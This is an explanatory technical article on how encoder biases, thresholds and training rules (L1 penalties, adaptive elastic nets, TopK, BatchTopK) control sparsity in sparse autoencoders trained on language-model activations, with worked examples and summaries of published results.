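# How Biases and Thresholds Control Sparsity in Sparse Autoencoders

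## What a sparse autoencoder is and what sets its sparsity

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on a language model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at some layer for each token of text. The SAE rewrites each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what neural networks compute, hope that each direction will stand for a concept a person can recognise. The number of directions in the sum depends on each direction's bias and threshold, and on the training rule that sets them.

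### Why neurons are a poor unit

Single neurons are poor units for studying a language model because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham et al., 2024), one of the first papers to apply SAEs to language models, starts from the same problem. Both papers give superposition as the suspected cause. According to this hypothesis, the network represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept.

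A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can exploit this. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often the features occurred. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important in one dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

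Features that share dimensions in this way interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon meet at 72 degrees, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature active at size 1 produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbour even when neither neighbour is present. Rare features are seldom active together, which keeps the interference low. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the condition as far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of their result carries over to real networks. The evidence for superposition in language models is more indirect, and much of it comes from SAEs that found interpretable directions.

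Polysemantic neurons may also have causes other than superposition. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition during training by forcing as few as one neuron to be active at a time, and still got neurons that mixed concepts. They explain this with a toy network that has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the network predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that mixes two features. So they left the language model as it was and decomposed its activations afterwards, using a squared-error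 loss, which need not favour mixing in the same way.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer, whose units researchers call latents. Take an activation vector $x$ with $d$ entries and an SAE with $M$ latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $d$. The encoder computes, for each latent $i$,

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_i, \qquad f_i = \sigma(z_i),$$

and the decoder rebuilds the vector as

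$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i \, d_i .$$

The product $w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}})$ is the latent's projection, which measures how strongly the centred input points along the latent's encoder direction $w_i$. Adding the encoder bias $b_i$ gives the pre-activation $z_i$. Some papers use "pre-activation" for the projection alone, but here it includes the bias. The activation function $\sigma$ turns the pre-activation into the latent's output. In the baseline design, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each $d_i$ is a dictionary direction, and a latent with output zero adds nothing to the sum.

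Training adjusts all these parameters by gradient descent to minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \, S(f).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$, penalizes the SAE for using many latents. Some designs drop the second term and use $\sigma$ to limit how many latents are active.

The SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely turns 512 neuron activations into 4,096 latent outputs. Infinitely many sets of outputs would fit the same activations, and only the requirement that nearly all outputs be zero narrows the choice enough to give a useful answer. Stronger algorithms than an SAE exist for recovering sparse vectors. Bricken and colleagues avoided them partly because these algorithms might find features that the language model itself could not read out, since a model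 layer has roughly the computing power of an SAE encoder. SAEs also scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations of GPT-4.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) does not subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ before encoding. The encoder can still compute exactly the same outputs, because the missing term $-w_i \cdot b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant that the encoder bias can absorb. But the bias then generally has a different value, so bias values from papers that use different conventions are not directly comparable.

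### Lowering the bias and raising the threshold

A latent fires when its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, written $\theta_i$. For a ReLU the threshold is zero. A JumpReLU has a positive threshold: it outputs zero up to $\theta_i$ and the unchanged pre-activation above it. In both cases the latent fires exactly when

$$w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) > \theta_i - b_i .$$

The bias and threshold affect which inputs activate a latent only through their difference, $\theta_i - b_i$, so lowering the bias by 0.4 selects the same inputs as raising the threshold by 0.4. The resulting activations differ because they include the bias but not the threshold.

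Suppose three inputs have projections 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9 on a latent. The feature is present only in the third input, and the two smaller values are interference of the kind the pentagon produces. One version of the latent uses a ReLU with bias −0.4, and the other uses a JumpReLU with bias 0 and threshold 0.4.

| Projection | ReLU, bias −0.4: pre-activation | ReLU output | JumpReLU, threshold 0.4: output |
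|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Both versions set the two false readings to zero. For the projection of 0.9, the ReLU outputs 0.5 and the JumpReLU outputs 0.9. The bias lowers the ReLU's output by 0.4 on every input for which the latent fires.

The decoder cannot correct this for all inputs. Multiplying the output by 1.8 would restore a projection of 0.9, but it would turn a projection of 0.5 into 0.18 and a projection of 1.4 into 1.8, so no single factor works for the whole range. Adding a constant through the decoder bias doesn't work either, because the constant would also be added on inputs where the latent is inactive.

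*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) uses a toy picture of this kind to motivate the JumpReLU. The motivation builds on an earlier paper by an overlapping team, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues), which separates the encoder's task of detecting that a feature is present from its task of estimating how large it is. A ReLU latent with only a bias to adjust can do one task better only by doing the other worse. An L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of the outputs, causes further underestimation of its own. The JumpReLU's separate threshold removes the conflict but introduces a jump that ordinary gradients cannot train.

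Weak activations of real latents can be unreliable. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the latent were Arabic, compared with 98% of those that raised its output above 5. A higher cut-off would exclude more of the non-Arabic tokens, but it would also miss some Arabic tokens that activate the latent weakly.

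### L0 and activation frequency

The usual measure of an SAE's sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per input. A latent's activation frequency $p_i$ is the fraction of inputs on which it fires. The two quantities are tied together. On one input, the number of active latents is a sum of ones and zeros, one for each latent. Averaging over inputs gives

$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}(f_i > 0)\right] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i, \qquad p_i = \Pr\left[\, w_i \cdot (x - b_{\text{dec}}) > \theta_i - b_i \,\right].$$

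The identity is exact even when the latents are correlated, because the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages. The bias acts through $p_i$, since lowering $b_i$ with the weights held fixed can only reduce $p_i$. A latent fires on 1% of inputs when its cut-off, $\theta_i - b_i$, is at the 99th percentile of its projections. Doubling $w_i$ doubles every projection, which has the same effect on firing as halving the cut-off.

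L0 is the sum of all the latents' firing rates, so very different SAEs can have the same L0. In an SAE with 1,000 latents and an L0 of 10, every latent might fire on 1% of inputs. In another SAE with the same totals, 20 latents might each fire on 40% of inputs, which contributes 8, and 80 might each fire on 2.5%, which contributes 2, while the remaining 900 never fire.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) measured a milder case on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It held L0 at 32 for three kinds of SAE and sampled latents from each. The median activation frequency was 0.43% for a standard SAE with a fixed number of active latents, 0.24% for one that also weighs each latent's effect on the model's predictions when choosing which to keep, and 1.10% for one trained to preserve the model's output. The SAE with the lowest median also had the most latents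 firing on over 10% of tokens, so even the median is not enough to describe how often an SAE's latents fire.

The exact percentages call for some caution. If half of a group of latents fire on at least 1.10% of tokens and L0 is 32, the group can contain at most about 5,800 latents. Olmo and colleagues used 15,360 latents in their other comparisons at this L0, and by their count only 29% of the latents in that kind of SAE were dead. Either the dictionaries here were smaller or the sample over-represented latents that fire often. In both cases, the conclusion that L0 does not determine the frequencies still holds.

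Dead latents, at the low end of the distribution, never or almost never fire. Definitions vary. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens, while Olmo and colleagues use five consecutive training batches. Dead latents add nothing to L0 and waste capacity. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% in their largest SAE with them. The share of dead latents also depends on L0. In the standard SAEs of Olmo and colleagues, it fell from 98% at an L0 of 3 to 26% at an L0 of 64.

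A latent can be alive without being useful. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues, found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these had the same encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. A latent's firing frequency, like L0, is an average, so it doesn't show which latents fire together.

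*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines dense latents, which are at the other end of the range, as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens adds as much to L0 as 4,000 latents that each fire on 0.01%. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found the same few dense latents in GPT-2 small, including one that fires more and more towards the end of the context (about 40% of tokens) and one that fires more towards the beginning (about 35%).

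Dense latents, which fire often, reflect something in the activations themselves and are not just a training defect. Sun and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by deleting the subspace that the dense latents span from the activations and training a new SAE on what remained. Far fewer dense latents appeared. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents did not have this effect. A rule that pushed every latent towards the same low frequency would therefore work against the structure of the activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a related problem with treating L0 as a single setting. In one SAE with an L0 of 750, it finds signs that the level was too high for some latents and too low for others.

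### The sparsity-reconstruction frontier

Allowing more active latents generally lowers the reconstruction error. To compare training methods, researchers therefore train SAEs with each method at different sparsity settings and plot error against L0. The curve of the lowest error a method reaches at each L0 is its sparsity-reconstruction frontier. If one method's curve lies below another's, that method reconstructs better with the same number of active latents.

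Error can mean the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, or how much worse the language model's predictions become when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ inside it. How good an SAE looks on the second measure depends on the scale. Gao and colleagues report that their 16-million-latent SAE preserves 98.2% of GPT-4's performance, where 0% is the very poor performance that remains when the activations are set to zero. They also report that, with the same substitution, GPT-4 predicts text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute.

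A better frontier also doesn't guarantee a more interpretable SAE. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by giving every possible activation vector its own latent, but it would explain nothing. At the other extreme, when they let 512 latents be active at once in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the SAEs learned many dense latents that were noticeably harder to interpret. We can use the frontier to rank two methods at a given L0, but not to find the right L0 or to see how a method spreads that L0 over the latents.

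Each point on the curve corresponds to $M$ separate cut-offs $\theta_i - b_i$, and training methods differ mainly in how they set them. A method can penalise activity with a fixed coefficient, keep a fixed number of latents active, learn a threshold for each latent, use feedback to adjust the penalty until L0 reaches a target, or use feedback to adjust the biases directly. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) propose a method of the last kind in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. They object that penalties and fixed counts give no direct control over how often an individual latent fires.

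## Sparsity penalties and their sensitivity to the coefficient

The simplest way to make an SAE sparse is to penalise it for using latents. Ideally the penalty would be L0 itself, but L0 is a count, and a small change to a weight or bias almost never changes a count. Its gradient is therefore zero nearly everywhere, which leaves gradient descent with nothing to follow. The usual substitute is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' outputs:

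$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i .$$

### How the penalty stops latents from firing

On every input where a latent fires, a small increase in its output costs $\lambda$ times that increase, however large the output already is. The bias feeds straight into the output, so the average gradient of the loss with respect to the bias is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b_i} = p_i \left( \lambda - 2\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \mid \text{latent } i \text{ fires} \,\right] \right).$$

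The $\lambda$ term pushes the bias down, and the reconstruction term pushes it up as long as the reconstruction contains too little of $d_i$. The two balance when the amount still missing along $d_i$, averaged over the inputs on which the latent fires, equals $\lambda/2$. As the bias falls, the latent stops firing on the inputs with the weakest projections. The loss has no term for the number of active latents, so L0 falls only as a side effect of making outputs smaller. If a latent no longer fires on any input, $p_i$ and the gradient are both zero, so the bias stops changing.

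The L1 penalty is also a poor approximation of L0. An output of 0.01 adds almost nothing to the penalty but adds as much to L0 as an output of 5. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) mention in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs trained with an L1 penalty tend to have many weak activations, which raise L0 and contribute little to the reconstruction.

An SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser. Halving every output and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each $d_i$ at 1, and most later work with L1 penalties does something similar.

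### Shrinkage

Take a single latent and an input that lies exactly along its direction, with size $x$. If the latent outputs $a$, the loss is

$$(a - x)^2 + \lambda a .$$

For a positive output $a$, the loss $(a - x)^2 + \lambda a$ has derivative $2(a - x) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. For $x = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the best output is 0.9, with a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total loss of 0.19. An output of 1 would reconstruct the input perfectly, but its loss would be 0.20. With $\lambda = 1$, the best output falls to 0.5.

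When $x$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best output is zero. A ReLU latent with bias $-\lambda/2$ computes the full solution, $\max(0, x - \lambda/2)$, which also subtracts $\lambda/2$ from strong activations. The reduction is proportionally largest for small activations. With $\lambda = 0.2$, an input of 0.5 shrinks by a fifth and an input of 0.2 shrinks by half.

Trained SAEs shrink activations too. Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions are too small or too large, where 1 means no bias. On a one-layer language model, the factor was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as $\lambda$ rose. They also found shrinkage with Pythia-2.8B, a larger model.

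Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of L1-trained SAEs and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's output. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to gated SAEs, which apply the penalty only to feature detection. The penalty therefore seems to worsen the SAE's directions as well as shrink its outputs. Other researchers have kept the penalty but changed its shape, for instance with a tanh function that levels off for large outputs.

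### Older work on biases

The link between sparsity and biases was known before anyone trained SAEs on language models. In *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) explain why an autoencoder needs a trainable encoder bias to become sparse. They assume that the data have mean zero and equal variance in all directions. Every unit's average projection is then zero, so its average pre-activation equals its bias.

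Without a bias, a unit whose projections are symmetric around zero fires half the time. A unit that fires on only 1% of inputs needs positive projections 99 times as large, on average, as its negative ones, because the two must sum to zero. Limiting the length of the weight vector limits how large these rare positive projections can be, and so how sparse the unit can get, but a negative bias removes this constraint.

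Arpit and colleagues also show that a penalty is certain to lower the average pre-activation at the next step if its gradient on the bias exceeds $2\sigma_r \sqrt{d}\, \lVert w_i \rVert$, where $\sigma_r$ is the typical reconstruction error per dimension. The reconstruction error can oppose the penalty with a gradient of at most this size. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and language-model activations don't satisfy the assumption of equal variance.

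Some early researchers penalised the hidden biases directly to push them towards negative values, but the weights can compensate. If the penalty moves a bias from −0.4 to −0.8 and the encoder weights double, the latent fires on the same inputs as before, with outputs twice as large. Fixing the length of the dictionary directions discourages this, because the decoder can't scale the outputs back down. But if the data are not centred, the encoder can add a component along the mean activation to $w_i$, which raises the projections by a similar amount on most inputs and offsets the lower bias. Arpit and colleagues give a related warning that the effect of $\lambda$ on the average pre-activation is largely unpredictable unless the length of the weight vectors is fixed.

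Penalties on the bias are still used, although not always for the same purpose. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) trains SAEs to steer a language model, which means changing its output by editing its activations. The loss contains an L1 penalty and a "bias decay" term, $\beta \lVert b \rVert_2^2$. This term pulls every bias towards zero, so for a negative bias it works against the L1 penalty. The experiments measure how well the steering works, so they give little evidence about how bias decay affects sparsity.

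*Zero-Bias Autoencoders and the Benefits of Co-Adapting Features* (Konda, Memisevic and Krueger, 2014) takes the opposite approach and removes the bias. It observes that regularised autoencoders tend to learn large negative biases, and attributes this to the same conflict between detecting a feature and estimating its size that later motivated the JumpReLU. For example, if two perpendicular units use the same weights to encode and decode and have no biases, they reconstruct every point in their plane at which both are active, but with biases of −0.4 they miss every such point by 0.4 along each direction.

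Their replacement amounts to a JumpReLU with no bias and a fixed threshold $\theta$. They trained it on reconstruction error alone, without a sparsity penalty, and used $\theta = 1$ for all units in most experiments. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, classifiers using the resulting features performed about as well as or better than classifiers using features from regularised autoencoders.

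The result doesn't transfer directly to interpretability, because Konda and colleagues dropped the threshold after training and classified images with ordinary ReLU outputs, which are much less sparse. A fixed threshold also has to suit the scale of the data. When they fine-tuned a classifier built on these features, the best threshold in their search was 0.7 instead of 1.

### From the coefficient to L0

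L0 depends on the data as well as on $\lambda$. In the one-latent example, $\lambda$ sets a cut-off of $\lambda/2$, and L0 depends on how many features exceed that cut-off on a typical input.

Suppose each input at one layer of a language model contains 20 perpendicular features of size 1, and each input at another layer contains 80 of size 0.5. The activations at both layers have a squared length of 20. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the cut-off is 0.4, and an ideal SAE has an L0 of 20 at the first layer and 80 at the second. With $\lambda = 1.2$, the cut-off is 0.6, and L0 is still 20 at the first layer but 0 at the second. Real features vary in size and overlap, so L0 would change more gradually, but there is no reason to expect the same relation between $\lambda$ and L0 at two layers or in two models.

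The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the activations and on how the loss is defined, so the same value can act very differently in two papers. Multiplying all activations by $c$ multiplies the squared error by $c^2$ but the L1 penalty only by $c$. The same $\lambda$ then acts like $\lambda/c$ did on the original data, so a layer with activations three times as large needs a coefficient three times as large. Researchers often rescale activations to a standard length to reduce this problem. Putting a factor of ½ in front of the squared error doubles the effective strength of $\lambda$, and averaging the error over the $d$ dimensions instead of summing it multiplies the strength by $d$.

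L0 changes during training even when $\lambda$ is fixed. Arpit and colleagues derive a bound on the opposing push on the bias that is proportional to the reconstruction error, which starts large and falls as the dictionary improves. Many training runs also increase $\lambda$ gradually over the first few thousand steps. For both reasons, a short trial run doesn't reliably predict the final L0.

Researchers train several SAEs with different coefficients and measure the L0 of each. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models, aiming for L0 values of about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820. For SAEs with a fixed number of active latents, they set these values directly. For standard L1 SAEs, they tried coefficients of 0.012, 0.015, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 and 0.060, and for gated SAEs, they searched a grid from 0.012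 to 0.080.

The standard grid spans a factor of 5 in $\lambda$, and the L0 targets span a factor of about 16. If the grid did cover the targets, L0 fell roughly as $\lambda^{-1.7}$, so doubling $\lambda$ cut L0 to less than a third. This is only an average over the range, but it suggests that a modest error in $\lambda$ causes a larger error in L0. Each attempt also takes a lot of compute, since Wang and colleagues trained every SAE on about 500 million tokens.

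When Rajamanoharan and colleagues varied $\lambda$ to trace sparsity-reconstruction frontiers, some of the curves were not monotonic, which they attribute to difficulties in training. Using feedback to tune $\lambda$ during a run can avoid much of the search for a good value.

### Feature starvation

The L1 penalty also leaves some latents dead. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (May 2026) proposed that these latents die because of the dictionary's geometry, not just because of poor training data. They call this feature starvation.

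Their argument starts from the LASSO, a classical statistical method. For a fixed dictionary and a given input, the LASSO finds the outputs that minimise the squared error plus the L1 penalty. Finding them normally takes an iterative algorithm, whereas an SAE encoder has to approximate the answer with one linear map and a ReLU.

The approximation becomes difficult when dictionary directions nearly coincide. Ignoring the penalty, if two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and the input moves by 0.01 along the line that separates them, the best-fitting outputs change by 0.1, ten times as much. This factor grows without limit as the cosine approaches 1, so the encoder would need ever larger weights. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent doesn't produce such weights, and that the pre-activations of the affected latents instead end up below zero, where the ReLU passes no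 gradient.

They propose a loss with two changes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i^2, \qquad w_i = \left( \frac{\bar{f}_{\text{ref}}}{\bar{f}_i} \right)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $w_i$ is a penalty weight for each latent, not its encoder direction. It depends on the latent's running average output, $\bar{f}_i$, relative to the average for the most active latents, $\bar{f}_{\text{ref}}$, and is clipped to lie between 0.01 and 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a latent whose average output is a hundredth of the reference gets a weight of 10. The penalty is an adaptive LASSO with only these weights, an elastic net with only the squared term, and an adaptive elastic net (AEN) with both.

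For one latent, the best output is $(x - \lambda_1 w_i)/(1 + 2\lambda_2)$, so an established latent with a small weight shrinks little. The squared term is there for stability. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that, with the weights held fixed, the optimal outputs never change by more than $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times the change in the input. But they chose $\lambda_2 = 10^{-4}$ on Pythia 70M and carried it over to a larger model, and at that value the bound is about 35, which is too weak to explain much. In the example with a cosine of 0.99, this squared term would reduce the factor only from 10 to 9.8.

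A more serious problem is that their explanation of the adaptive weights contradicts their formula. They attribute AEN's results to heavier penalties on very active latents, which would let other latents contribute more, but the formula gives active latents the smallest weights. Either the code differs from the formula or the improvement has another cause.

The claim that overlapping directions cause starvation is better supported. In a synthetic test, Chaudhry and colleagues built 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions and activated 16 at a time. All methods worked reasonably well when the directions were independent. When the directions were strongly correlated, 97.7% of the latents died in a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest pre-activations, at an L0 of 16. AEN lost 40.9% of its latents, and most adaptive LASSO runs collapsed to an L0 below 2. The most striking death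 rates come from TopK, which has no L1 penalty, even though the theory is about L1.

The main test on a real model used SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on the 512-dimensional activations at layer 3 of Pythia 70M. Each run used about 205 million tokens, and the comparisons between AEN and TopK used three random seeds. The extra terms required a larger hyperparameter search, with 12 settings for the elastic net, 36 for the adaptive LASSO and at least 72 for AEN, compared with six for TopK and five for plain L1 ($\lambda_1$ from 0.0005 to 0.05). The paper reports that only $\lambda_1$ needs adjusting in practice once the other values are set.

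Plain L1 lost up to about 25% of the activations' magnitude at an L0 of about 22 and was very sensitive to its coefficient. Shrinkage explains only part of this loss, because even an unbiased SAE's imperfect reconstructions are smaller than the input. The elastic net left more than 200 latents active, and many adaptive LASSO runs collapsed again. AEN avoided both failures. The table compares AEN with TopK on Pythia 70M and on Llama 3.1 8B, where the SAEs had 131,072 latents. Explained variance is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures.

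| Model | Approximate L0 | Dead latents: TopK | Dead latents: AEN | Explained variance: TopK | Explained variance: AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
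| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

AEN keeps more latents alive in every row except the first, and it spreads activity more evenly. On Pythia at an L0 of about 128, the most active 10% of latents account for 48% of all firing, compared with 86% for TopK. But its reconstruction is worse throughout, and the difference is large on Llama, where AEN with about 126 active latents explains less variance than TopK with 32.

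The TopK baseline is also weaker than the version most researchers use. Chaudhry and colleagues trained every method without auxiliary losses or resampling, the usual remedies for dead latents. That is a fair way to isolate the effect of the loss function, but it leaves open whether AEN beats TopK with those remedies in place.

It is also unclear whether the additional living latents are useful. At an L0 of about 32 on Pythia, a tenth of AEN's latents have a neighbour with a cosine similarity of at least 0.63, against 0.33 for TopK, which suggests that AEN's latents overlap more. Chaudhry and colleagues count this higher figure as an advantage, but on Llama, where AEN's figure is lower than TopK's, they count that as an advantage too. They did not test whether people can interpret the latents. They acknowledge that reaching a chosen L0 still requires tuning $\lambda_1$, which is less direct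 than fixing the number of active latents.

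## Keeping a fixed number of active latents: TopK and BatchTopK

A TopK SAE keeps the K largest pre-activations on each input and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals K. Researchers choose K directly and have no sparsity coefficient to tune. *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2014) introduced the method for images, and Gao and colleagues adapted it to language models.

### How TopK works

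Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the pre-activation $z_i$ of every latent, including its encoder bias if it has one.
2. Keep the K largest and set all others to zero.
3. Rebuild the input from the K survivors and measure the squared error.
4. Adjust the decoder bias and the weights and biases of those K latents to reduce the error.

TopK's main loss is only $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$. Without an L1 penalty, the gradient on a latent's bias has no $\lambda$ term and reaches zero when the reconstruction contains, on average, the right amount of $d_i$. TopK therefore avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Gao and colleagues checked this by freezing the choice of active latents in trained SAEs and re-optimising only the sizes of their outputs. The best outputs tended to be larger than the encoder's in L1-trained SAEs, but not in TopK SAEs.

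In TopK, the encoder biases can shift activity from one latent to another, but they can't change L0. TopK acts like a JumpReLU whose threshold moves with each input so that exactly K pre-activations lie above it. If we add the same constant to every bias, the threshold moves up by that constant and the same latents fire. If we lower a single bias, that latent fires less often and others take its place. Gao and colleagues leave the encoder bias out of their definition of TopK. In a test on GPT-2 small, removing it made no difference to the final error, although training converged slightly more slowly.

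Picking the largest pre-activations doesn't always pick the right latents, because overlapping directions interfere. Makhzani and Frey prove a condition under which it does. Suppose an input is an exact sum of K dictionary directions of length 1, with sizes from $z_1$ (largest) down to $z_K$ (smallest), and let $\mu$ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. Interference changes each projection by at most $K\mu z_1$, so the K largest projections belong to the right latents if

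$$K\mu \le \frac{z_K}{2 z_1}.$$

The condition is too strict for language models. Even when all sizes are equal, it requires $K\mu \le 0.5$. By the Welch bound, any 32,768 directions in the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.036, so the theorem covers at most 14 active latents. Interference is typically much weaker than this worst case, and selection may work well for larger $K$, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

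### Dead latents

A latent outside the top K gets no gradient from the reconstruction error. Makhzani and Frey observed the effect of this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with a small K of 15. In the first few passes through the data, individual units became tied to groups of training images, much as in a clustering algorithm. Later passes selected and reinforced the same units, and the rest stayed dead.

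To fix this, they started with K = 100, where every unit has a good chance of being selected. They lowered K linearly to 15 over the first half of training and kept it there for the second half.

Gao and colleagues keep K constant and add an auxiliary loss, which they call AuxK. During training they take the error left by the main reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and let the dead latents with the largest pre-activations (typically 512 of them) produce their own reconstruction $\hat{e}$ of it. The full loss is

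$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}.$$

Dead latents then receive a gradient that trains them to reconstruct what the active latents miss. The extra term increases training compute by about 10%. Gao and colleagues also initialize each encoder direction parallel to its dictionary direction, and they attribute most of the drop in dead latents to these two changes together.

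### Sharing the budget across a batch

TopK uses the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest constraining the average number instead. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) does this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For $b$ inputs, BatchTopK keeps the $b \times K$ largest pre-activations, wherever in the batch they occur. It uses the same auxiliary loss as TopK.

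With three inputs, five latents and K = 2, TopK keeps the two largest activations for each input, while BatchTopK keeps the six largest across all three inputs.

| Input | Pre-activations of latents 1 to 5 | TopK keeps | BatchTopK keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 |
| B | 0.2, 1.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.0 | 1.2, 0.3 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.6 |

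If the five directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations are the true sizes, the squared error is the sum of the squares of the discarded values, which is 0.86 for TopK and 0.37 for BatchTopK. TopK discards 0.7 from input A, which adds 0.49 to the error, and keeps 0.3 in input B, which reduces the error by only 0.09.

*Priors in Time* (2025) describes the same difference in terms of Lagrange multipliers, the coefficients that turn constraints into penalties. TopK has a separate multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. BatchTopK thus resembles a penalty whose coefficient adjusts itself to give an average of K active latents per input.

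### The global threshold

Under BatchTopK, whether a latent fires on one input depends on the other inputs in the batch. If input C shared a batch with two copies of input B, the six largest values would include C's 0.4, which BatchTopK discarded above. This dependence is awkward after training, because a researcher studying a sentence wants the active latents to depend on that sentence alone.

Bussmann and colleagues therefore switch to a JumpReLU after training, with one threshold $\theta$ for all latents. They record the smallest pre-activation that survives in each of a number of batches and average these values:

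$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\left[\, \min \{ f_{ij} : f_{ij} > 0 \} \,\right],$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the output of latent $j$ on input $i$. In the example, the smallest survivor is 0.5. If the next batch gave 0.44, the estimate from the two would be 0.47. Real batches are much larger. With 4,096 inputs and K = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 values, so their minimum should vary little between similar batches. Other implementations differ in the details: *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) estimates the threshold from selection statistics gathered during training, and *VFUSE* (2026) uses a learned one.

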